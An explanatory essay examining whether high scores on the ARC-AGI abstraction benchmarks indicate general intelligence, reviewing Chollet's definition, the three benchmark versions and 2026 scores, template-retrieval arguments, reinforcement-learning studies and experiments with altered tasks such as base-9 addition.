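# Why high scores on abstraction benchmarks need not show general intelligence: the skeptics' arguments and the evidence

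## What abstraction benchmarks test and what the skeptics deny

An abstraction benchmark is a test in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Psychologists have used such puzzles in intelligence tests since the 1930s, and AI researchers now give them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known series is ARC-AGI, whose first version (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1) came out in 2019. Its creator, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, hoped it could measure something like human general intelligence. The strongest models now score near the top on all three versions, but skeptics think a model can do this without general intelligence. They give four different reasons.

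### A small grid puzzle

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 consist of coloured grids. An invented one, simpler than most, goes like this.

The solver sees three demonstration pairs, each consisting of an input grid and its correct output. Every grid is five cells by five, and black except for a few coloured cells. The first input has a blue two-by-two square near the top and a single blue cell near the bottom, and the output keeps only the square. The second input has a green bar of three cells above a green bar of two, and the output keeps only the bar of three. The third input has a red block of six cells above a single red cell, and the output keeps only the block. The test grid, whose output the solver does not see, has one yellow cell in the top row and a yellow bar of four in the bottom row.

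Most people would probably choose the rule "keep the largest shape and erase the rest" and draw a black grid with the yellow bar along the bottom, which is the correct answer. Scoring requires an exact match, so a solver that draws the bar but leaves the single yellow cell in place gets 24 of 25 cells right and scores zero. A random guess would almost certainly fail, since ten colours can fill a five-by-five grid in 10^25 ways.

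Another rule, keeping the highest shape, also fits the three pairs but gives the wrong answer on this test grid. If the puzzle's author had put the yellow bar at the top, both rules would have produced the same grid, and we could not have told from the score whether a solver had compared sizes or looked only at position. Size is the intended rule here because it uses the concept the author had in mind, while position is an unintended rule, meaning one that fits the examples by some other pattern.

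Real tasks vary far more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced 1,000 of them, with an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs each and grids of up to 30 cells a side. The solver also has to decide how large the output grid should be. In one task reproduced in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026), the solver has to draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around red line segments that serve as axes. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid; the current rules allow two. He also restricted the content to what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions infants seem to start with: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small quantities can grow or shrink, and space has an elementary geometry. No task needs language or pictures of real objects.

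Two older kinds of test also come up in this debate. In a letter-string analogy, the solver is shown that abc changes to abd and has to find what ijk changes to. If the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, the answer is ijl. A puzzle in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic IQ test, typically shows a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing. The shape, number or shading of the figures follows rules along the rows and columns, and the solver usually picks the missing figure from a handful of options. ARC-AGI has no options to pick from or eliminate.

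### Three versions, and who gets to see the tasks

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder. A task may take several steps that depend on one another, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the benchmarks.

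ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and drops the demonstration pairs. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys, an undo and a click, but no instructions, rules or stated goal, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions a solver needs compared with people who see the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level earns (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above human level. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1%. Later levels count more than early ones. A total of 100% therefore means the model finished every level and was, overall, at least about as efficient as the baseline player.

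The foundation keeps some tasks secret in all three versions. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them, so a score on those proves little. The semi-private set is unpublished, but to test a commercial model the foundation must send the tasks to a company's servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. Official scores for commercial models come from this set. The foundation uses the fully private set for competitions and shares it with only a few partners. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, and its designers deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

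The common statement that humans score 100% on these tests means that each task can be solved by someone, not that a typical person can solve them all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public had to solve each task. Vahdati and colleagues note that the average participant in the ARC-AGI-2 study scored only 60%.

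### The scores in November 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* table gives these figures, among many others, for models tested in October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
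| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

At least ten models share the same 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that version no longer separates the leaders. Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the same puzzles, within two points of GPT-6.2, but makes almost no progress in the games. A model can therefore do well on the puzzles without being able to learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, at least under the conditions of the test.

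Those conditions matter a good deal for ARC-AGI-3. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its notes or reasoning, and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results, Faisal (2026) gives GPT-6.2's scores as 70.3% and 100%, and Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Standard harness as 81.2%.

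The foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness. That is reasonable, but the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the test humans take, because human players remember what they were just thinking without having to write it down.

### Skill, and how to buy it

Chollet's 2019 paper rests on a distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system does a given task. Intelligence, in his sense, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a wide range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and its experience. A stripped-down version of his formula is:

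$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how far the test cases go beyond what the practice cases prepare a system for. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it learns from. Because priors and experience are in the denominator, two systems with the same skill can differ enormously in intelligence if one needed a thousand times more practice, or if its engineers programmed the answers into it.

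Unlimited priors or unlimited data can produce any level of skill. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess, because its engineers had supplied what a person would have had to learn. Chollet illustrates the effect of unlimited data with a lookup table that records a vast number of situations in a video game, along with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one on record and plays its move. With enough records it could beat any video game while having almost no power to generalize. He saw a real case in OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

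A test of a particular skill can reveal general ability in people but fail to do so in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability to learn it is useful for much else. An observer can therefore safely infer a person's general ability from their skill at chess. That inference depends on how people acquire skills, and there is no reason to assume that a program acquires them the same way.

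Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to prevent developers from raising scores through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. The tasks were all different and drew only on core knowledge, and some were kept secret. The ARC Prize Foundation now believes that training data raised some scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 anyway, whether or not any company intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent new grid tasks and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats the process, possibly for millions of tasks. Keeping the test tasks secret does not help much if they closely resemble the invented ones.

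The paper's evidence that this happened is fairly thin. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as plain integers, in a prompt that never mentioned ARC-AGI, yet its reasoning used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta). This is hard to explain unless its training included plenty of ARC-AGI data. But the colour names don't show how much that familiarity affected its score.

One can also reject Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. The speaker who answers the questions in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, though he grants that efficiency is a sign of it. An older definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from some 70 others in 2007, requires only that an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments.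 By that standard, a model with enough skills across enough fields would count as intelligent however it acquired them. Part of the dispute over ARC-AGI scores is about which definition to use, and no experiment will resolve that part. Chollet presents his definition as a useful one among several valid ones. The rest of the argument uses his definition because it describes what the benchmark is meant to measure.

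### Performance and competence

A score is performance, a system's result on one test under certain conditions. Competence is the underlying ability that the test's designers want to measure. The terms come from linguistics, where competence is what speakers know of their language and performance is what they actually say, including slips and hesitations. Chollet similarly argues that in psychological testing an ability is a theoretical construct, and a test score is only indirect evidence of it.

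Performance overstates competence when a solver of the yellow-bar puzzle gets full marks by looking for the highest shape, but it can also understate competence. In July 2026 OpenAI's researchers could not see why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness. The score tripled when the researchers turned on two settings, one that let the model retain its earlier reasoning and one that condensed its history. The model then finished all six levels of a game in which the official leaderboard showed no leading model getting past the first. A skeptic who distrusts high scores because performance can differ from competence has to be equally careful with low ones, including the 2.55% above.

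### Two claims and four arguments

Skeptics sometimes conflate two claims that need different support. Hardly anyone denies the weaker one, that a high score *could* occur without general intelligence. Chollet warned in 2019 that his test might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts", and that nobody had yet established whether success on it predicted success at anything else. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans had written a program, ANALOGY, that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, though the intelligence involved was plainly his rather than the program's. When GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September 2026, ARC Prize repeated that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called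 the result impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability behind it is.

The stronger claim is that current models *do* get their scores without general intelligence. This is an empirical claim about particular systems, and it does not follow from the weaker one, which holds for every finite test ever given, including the ones people take. Supporting it requires evidence about how the models reach their answers or about what happens to them elsewhere. Skeptics have offered four arguments:

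- Models reuse reasoning templates, solution procedures that they absorbed in training and can retrieve and fill in with new particulars.
- Models fail when someone alters a familiar task so that the usual procedure gives the wrong answer, for instance by moving arithmetic from base 10 to base 9.
- Models exploit format regularities, patterns in how designers build or encode the tasks, and so find answers without the intended concept.
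- Models, or the systems around them, buy their scores with costly search, generating many candidate solutions and keeping those that fit the examples.

The last of these does not fit neatly with Chollet's 2019 definition. His formula gives a system less credit the more it relies on priors and experience. He mentions that computation, time and energy could also be counted, but leaves them out. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, so it penalizes blind trial and error in the game but not reasoning between moves, however long. Someone who objects to search that uses a lot of computation is therefore either adding a term to the definition or arguing that search substitutes for the ability to generalize, and the second claim needs separate evidence.

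### How much a high score should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives a way to see what the arguments do to the inference. Let *G* mean that a model has general intelligence and *H* that it scores high. Then:

$$P(G \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(H \mid G)\,P(G) + P(H \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose someone is 20% confident that the model is generally intelligent, and thinks a generally intelligent model would score high 90% of the time. How much a high score should raise their confidence depends on how often a narrow system would also score high. If a narrow system would do so 10% of the time, their confidence should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If it would do so 60% of the time, their confidence should rise only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

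Even in the second case, the high score is some evidence, since it raises confidence from 20% to 27%. It would be no evidence only if narrow systems scored high as often as general ones. The final confidence also depends on the starting confidence. Someone who began at 50% would end at 90% in the first case and 60% in the second, so two people can accept the same scores and the same skeptical arguments, yet one can end above 50% and the other below it.

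A narrow system is more likely to score high if templates, format regularities or search make the benchmark easy, and the more likely that is, the weaker a high score is as evidence of general intelligence. Altered tasks provide further evidence about a particular model. If a model scores high and then fails on a changed version of the tasks, the failure can lower the posterior probability that it is generally intelligent, even for someone who thought the benchmark was a good one.

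The three ARC-AGI versions should not count as three independent observations either. The first two share a format, so a model trained on a million invented grid puzzles has an advantage on both. ARC-AGI-3 has less in common with them, as the sharp drop in Inkling 2 Small's score suggests, so a high score on it probably deserves more weight than another point or two on the earlier versions.

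## The theoretical argument that models reuse stored reasoning templates

Chollet thinks of a language model as a large store of small programs. Training on human text fits millions of these programs into the model, such as how to sort a list or convert miles to kilometres. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model runs it on the prompt's contents. The programs are smooth mathematical functions, so the model can also interpolate between them, or blend them. Chollet argues that this gives only local generalization, meaning that the model succeeds on tasks close to its training data and fails on tasks further from it.

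One of his illustrations is the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In 2024 he said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but not nine. A solver that had the general procedure could shift by nine as easily as by three.

### Two ways to solve ax + b = c

Most people who can solve 3*x* + 5 = 2 learned a procedure at school for equations of the form *ax* + *b* = *c*: subtract *b* from *c*, then divide by *a*. This gives (2 − 5)/3 = −1 for 3*x* + 5 = 2, and 1.5 for 2*x* + 3 = 6. Chollet grants that language models can apply such procedures, and that this may be called reasoning. But he considers it only one step up from memorizing that the answer to 3*x* + 5 = 2 is −1, because the solver has memorized a procedure instead of an answer.

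Someone who knew only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide would have to construct the recipe, for example by trying short sequences of operations. Each sequence starts from *c*, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies by or divides by either *a* or *b*. This allows 8 one-step recipes and 64 two-step ones. They could check each recipe on 3*x* + 5 = 2 by running it and putting the result back into the equation. Only two of the 72 pass, the school recipe and "subtract *a* from *c*", which works by accident because 2 − 3 is also −1. On 2*x* + 3 = 6 the accidental recipe gives 4, which is wrong, so a second equation is enough to eliminate it.

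Chollet calls this program synthesis. He thinks it is by far the more valuable kind of reasoning because it works on tasks that nobody prepared the solver for. However, the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of steps. With eight choices per step, there are about a billion possible ten-step programs, so a practical solver needs some way to judge which ones to try first. Chollet proposed using a neural network to guide a conventional search.

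### The prediction of June 2024

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the following year's largest language model wouldn't saturate ARC-AGI-1. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that one would reach 80% by then.

Chollet had decent evidence. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored about 5%, while programs that blindly enumerated candidate solutions had reached up to 50% years earlier. The solutions were therefore short and simple, but language models couldn't find them. The grid format didn't seem to be the obstacle, because a model fine-tuned on particular tasks could solve small variations of those tasks. The best entry based on a language model, by the researcher Jack Cole, scored 35%, but it retrained itself on every test puzzle before answering. Chollet said such systems got 1 or 2% without that step.

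Chollet's prediction made an exception for models trained on millions of similar puzzles. Such a model might reach 80% because some of those puzzles overlapped with the test, and he would still call that memorization. He would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to something truly new relative to its training data. Patel suggested one possible case, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to see what evidence could have ruled it out.

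Patel reported that his more optimistic friends agreed that something was missing, but expected reinforcement learning to add deliberate reasoning fairly easily. Chollet called this an empirical question, but guessed that deliberate reasoning would be the hard part and scaling up the memory the easy part.

### What Chollet conceded after o3

Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private set, at enormous cost, and 75.7% with less computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He kept his old description for the earlier GPT models, under the name "memorize, fetch, apply". For o3, he proposed that a chain of thought, the series of steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, is itself a program written in ordinary language. He supposed that o3 generates many such programs for each puzzle,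 uses another model to rate how promising they are, and backtracks until it finds a good one. This would be program synthesis in his sense, with the language model supplying the intuition.

Chollet admitted that he was guessing at the mechanism. His main concession, that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, does not depend on that guess. In June, he had thought language models could not do this.

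How badly this reflects on the original argument is debatable. Chollet had always allowed that a language model inside a search loop might escape the limits of retrieval, so if o3 works roughly as he guessed, he was right about the missing ingredient. He was wrong about how hard it would be to add, and Patel's friends were closer. The escape clause doesn't help him much either. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, which comes to about 300 puzzles rather than millions. (OpenAI disclosed little else about the training, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without those puzzles, so outsiders couldn't tell how much they had contributed.)

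Chollet still had two reservations about o3. The first was that its programs are written in ordinary language, so they can't be run on the demonstration pairs to expose errors, as Python programs can. Another model has to evaluate them instead, and it may judge wrongly on unfamiliar material. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, had learned by playing against itself.

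Both reservations now look weaker. By late 2025, competitors for the ARC Prize were using language models to write solutions in Python and revise them until they reproduced every demonstration pair. Researchers also routinely train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without any human-written reasoning at that stage. But the dependence on worked examples may only have moved to earlier stages of training, where developers now often include large numbers of machine-written ones.

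### Reasoning tied to knowledge

A year after o3, ARC Prize (2025) made a new version of the argument in its review of that year's competition. It credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle problems for which they have no ready method. But it held that their reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remains tied to the model's knowledge. The review said AI can reliably automate a kind of task if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the domain and something can check the answers.

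The cited evidence mostly supports the claim that knowledge plus a checkable signal may be enough for success. It includes rising ARC-AGI-2 scores, a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a leading university programming contest. But the skeptical conclusion also requires that success be impossible, or at least rare, without that knowledge and signal. Successes in well-covered domains can't establish this, which would take results on tasks of similar difficulty in domains that the training data barely covered.

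The comparison with people also seems too strong. Chollet himself told Patel that effective reasoning needs memory and that knowledge supplies its building blocks. A first-rate mathematician who knows no chemistry cannot plan the synthesis of a drug. A more defensible claim is that people's performance declines more slowly than models' performance does as problems become less familiar. Researchers could test this, but they would need a way to measure how far a problem is from what a person or model already knows.

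The technical report *ARC Prize 2025*, which followed in January 2026, placed the required knowledge in the pretraining corpus, the text on which developers first train the model, rather than in the model itself. This small change of wording makes the claim easier to test, because researchers can search a corpus without querying the model.

### Ever larger sets of templates

Some skeptics in online discussions of AI forecasts make a looser version of the argument. They think language models have improved only by acquiring more templates. As the collection grows, the closest template fits the problem better, the model gets better at filling in the details, and a long chain of thought gives it time to improve the fit. People, they say, can instead reshape a stored template until it matches the problem almost exactly.

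One of them compares the difference to that between colouring in an irregular outline with a pencil and covering it with paper cutouts of standard shapes. Enough cutouts can match the outline as closely as anyone likes, but complicated outlines need far more of them. The writer thought the method might be so inefficient that models using it would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. That prediction failed. The rest of the argument allows that a large enough collection of templates would match human reliability, so it sets no limit on what a model can score.

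### Early studies of the mechanism

Two studies of older models looked for traces of stored procedures in what the models got right.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented multi-digit multiplication and two other kinds of problem as computation graphs, with intermediate results as nodes and arrows showing what each result depends on. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even after much longer training. For each test problem, the researchers counted how often the complete chains of calculation leading to its intermediate results had occurred in the training data. These chains had occurred much more often for problems the model got right. The models were also nearly perfect at single steps but got worse as steps accumulated.

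Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of solutions instead of learning to multiply. They acknowledged that the counts are only correlations, and common fragments might also be easier ones. Still, the models did single steps well but failed on larger problems, as one would expect if they had stored fairly large pieces and could not assemble new ones from small steps.

They added a theoretical argument that errors should build up. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, *c* the chance of getting back to a correct value after a mistake, and *s*ₙ the chance of being right after *n* steps. Then

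$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c, \qquad\text{which tends to a ceiling of}\qquad \frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}.$$

With ε at 1% and *c* at 0.1%, the ceiling on long problems is about 9%. The authors assumed that *c* is small because they thought of recovery as luck. A model that notices and corrects half of its mistakes has a *c* of about 50%, so its ceiling is about 98%. The argument therefore applies much less to reasoning models, which often check their work.

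*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much individual training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The study used a sample of 5 million documents from the pretraining data, and 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. One of the mathematical tasks was solving linear equations for *x*, as in Chollet's example.

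The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The influential documents for these questions tended to show the method. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and textbook passages that applied the slope formula to other numbers. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to others.

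Ruis and colleagues describe this strategy as unlike retrieval. Chollet would presumably call it retrieval of a procedure, and their results are compatible with that description. Documents that helped with one type of mathematics mostly did not help with another, which suggests separate procedures rather than a general skill, although a pupil's notes on slopes don't help much with arithmetic either. The study is better evidence against the simpler view that models look up answers. Ruis and colleagues do not rule out that the models relied on rare documents missing from the sample, but they think this unlikely because many of the answers were in the sample and had little influence.

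### Whether reasoning training creates new procedures

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This might teach the model new procedures, or only when to use the ones it already has.

Researchers often test this by giving the trained model and its base model (the same network before RL) many attempts at each problem and comparing the results. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a base model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If RL then raises its single-attempt success rate to 96%, it may have made the model more reliable without teaching it a new method.

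Much of the evidence is consistent with this argument. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model had failed before RL and solved after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

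A small change to how an answer begins can bring the ability out. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the open base model Olmo-3-7B to begin its answers with a full stop, a paragraph break and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with RL. "Okay" works because it opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in a late stage of the model's training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and repeated a shortened version of this stage, accuracy on answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay" in the same model.

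This is very good evidence that a cue can retrieve the habit of working through a problem at length, but the model still has to find the particular solution. The cue helps less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 questions from a demanding American mathematics contest, on which RL had raised a small model's accuracy from 10% to 19%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain. Substituting the RL model's preferred word wherever the two models disagreed, about 4% of the time, recovered 90%. RL had therefore mostly improved the model's choices at a few points, and the base model could write nearly everything else.

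Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, ran an experiment close to Chollet's example. They invented an arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers and gave a small model two kinds of problem, carrying out a series of operations and solving for an unknown starting number. They taught some copies of the model to work forward, others to work backward from the end, and others to do both. Then they applied RL on longer problems. The copies that knew both strategies learned which to use and reached at least 95%. The copies that knew only one improved on the problems it suited but made essentially no progress on the others, and none invented the missing strategy. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the RL was brief, so the result is weak evidence about what a frontier model would do.

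*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence against this argument. The researchers built puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, and wrote them in a new notation that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters scored zero even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, since it had no successes to reinforce. The researchers then rewarded partial solutions for a while before switching to a strict pass or fail. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, eventually reaching 100% on puzzles held out from training.

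Defenders of the template argument can reply that only the notation was new, because the puzzles resemble the design of finite-state machines, which is textbook computer science. They may be right, but going from no successes in 128 attempts to solving everything does not look much like picking a stored procedure more often.

Results on combining skills are mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on two separate mathematical skills rarely enabled a model to solve problems that needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that required a new strategy. Training on combinations works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems improved on chains of three, with one 4-billion-parameter model rising from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining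 given numbers. The models then solved larger problems and problems with structures absent from training, although some lopsided structures remained difficult. It seems that small models can learn to recombine what they know, but usually only with practice at recombining.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments bear only indirectly on the template argument, because they mostly test what training adds, while Chollet's question is whether a model can construct a new procedure after training stops. If RL only brings out what the base model could already do, that hidden ability might be a set of fixed templates, or it might be an ability to build new solutions from small parts. And if a model acquires a new procedure over hundreds of training steps, that does not show that it can construct one while working on a single puzzle.

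### How large the parts are

People also reason with parts they have learned. Chollet agreed with Patel that most of what we learn in school is memorization, that people are always somewhere between pure pattern matching and pure reasoning, and that the difference between people and models is "a matter of degree". The dispute is therefore about how small a model's templates are and how freely it can combine them, more than about whether it uses them.

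Solvers that store different methods can all solve 3*x* + 5 = 2. One might store "subtract *b*, then divide by *a*", which works for equations of the form *ax* + *b* = *c*. Another might store "undo the operations in reverse order", which also handles 7(*x* − 2)/3 = 14 and many forms that are new to it. A third might store only the four operations and search for a sequence that works. A score on equations like 3*x* + 5 = 2 cannot distinguish these solvers. In principle, one could distinguish them by testing increasingly unfamiliar forms and seeing where each solver fails.

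A solver that can freely chain 1,000 small procedures, five at a time, has 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible chains, too many for each to have appeared in the training data. Calling it a retrieval system would be misleading, because it retrieves the individual procedures but combines them to produce its solutions.

### What would count against each version

The different versions of the argument are open to refutation to very different degrees.

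- In June 2024 the claim was that language models fetch stored programs and cannot build new ones. Success on many unfamiliar tasks would count against it. Chollet judged that o3 had provided this, so for reasoning models he has given the claim up himself. It might still describe models that answer without a chain of thought.
- The claim that reasoning goes only as far as knowledge would be in trouble if models did well in domains that someone had shown, in advance, to be nearly absent from the training data. The robot puzzles of Sun and colleagues are a small test of this kind. Most models scored close to zero on the medium-level puzzles, as the claim predicts, but GPT-5 solved some despite the unfamiliar notation, and no model solved the hard ones. AI proofs of open mathematical problems are a weaker test, because mathematics has both a huge literature and reliable ways to check a proof.
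- The claim that RL only brings out existing abilities is testable at 64 or 128 attempts. It stops being testable if the number of attempts has no limit. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce every proof by accident. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved and suggests that RL is most likely to unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of what the base model can do.
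- The claim that progress means more and better templates rules out nothing, unless its supporters say beforehand how large the templates are and where they will run out. Whatever a model solves, one can always say that it must have had a template close enough.

The knowledge claim can also become true by definition, if a model's success is the only evidence that it had enough knowledge. Outsiders can avoid this with open models such as Olmo, whose training data they can search. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so the most refutable version of the argument is hardest to test on the models whose scores started the dispute.

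I would not say that this makes the weakest version false.

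## Controlled experiments that alter familiar tasks

Chollet's remark about the Caesar cipher, that language models could shift letters by three places but not by nine, suggests a general test. If a model solves a task by retrieving a stored procedure, its accuracy should fall sharply after a small change that makes the procedure give wrong answers, whereas a solver that understands the task should still do well. Researchers have run many such tests since 2023. They take a task that models do well, create a counterfactual variant by changing one assumption while keeping the reasoning the same, and measure how far accuracy falls.

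A fall on its own is hard to interpret, because the changed task may simply be harder. The better experiments therefore give both versions to people as well, and compare the drops:

$$\text{excess drop} = (M_{\text{familiar}} - M_{\text{altered}}) - (H_{\text{familiar}} - H_{\text{altered}})$$

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% on a familiar task to 50% on a variant, while people's falls from 85% to 80%, the model drops 35 points more than people do. The variant's extra difficulty can't easily explain that difference.

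### One analogy in two alphabets

Letter-string analogies suit this design well. In the earlier example, where abc changed to abd and ijk to ijl, each change replaced the last letter with the next one in the ordinary alphabet.

A puzzle can also use an invented alphabet, such as one with eight letters in the order h d m b f g k c. The solver sees h d m change to h d b and has to change b f g in the same way. In this alphabet b comes straight after m, so the last letter again moved one place along. The letter after g is k, so the answer is b f k. A solver that reverted to the ordinary alphabet would replace g with h and answer b f h. One that noticed only that the last letter became b would answer b f b.

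Both problems use the same idea of a next letter. The second only changes the order of the letters, and the solver can see the new order.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built variants of 11 tasks and gave them to GPT-4 and three other language models of the time. One task was adding two-digit numbers, and its variant used base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 37 in base 9, the solver adds 5 and 7, which makes one nine with three left over, so it writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63. Adding them in base 10 gives 62.

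GPT-4's accuracy, when the prompt told it to think step by step, was as follows:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Comprehension check | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The comprehension check tests whether the model made errors because it ignored the instruction about the base. The model must give the next whole number after a given one, such as 10 after 8 in base 9. GPT-4 nearly always did this correctly, so it was mostly following the instruction about the base and still added wrongly.

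When given no examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to 10. One would expect this if accuracy depended on how often the training data had covered a base.

Some of the other drops were just as large. GPT-4 worked out the output of 74% of short Python programs, but only 25% when told that list positions started at one instead of zero. Its accuracy in judging whether a four-move chess opening was legal fell from 88% to 54% when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, even though it had correctly answered every question about the new squares. Guessing gives 50%. The drop was smaller in logic problems, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

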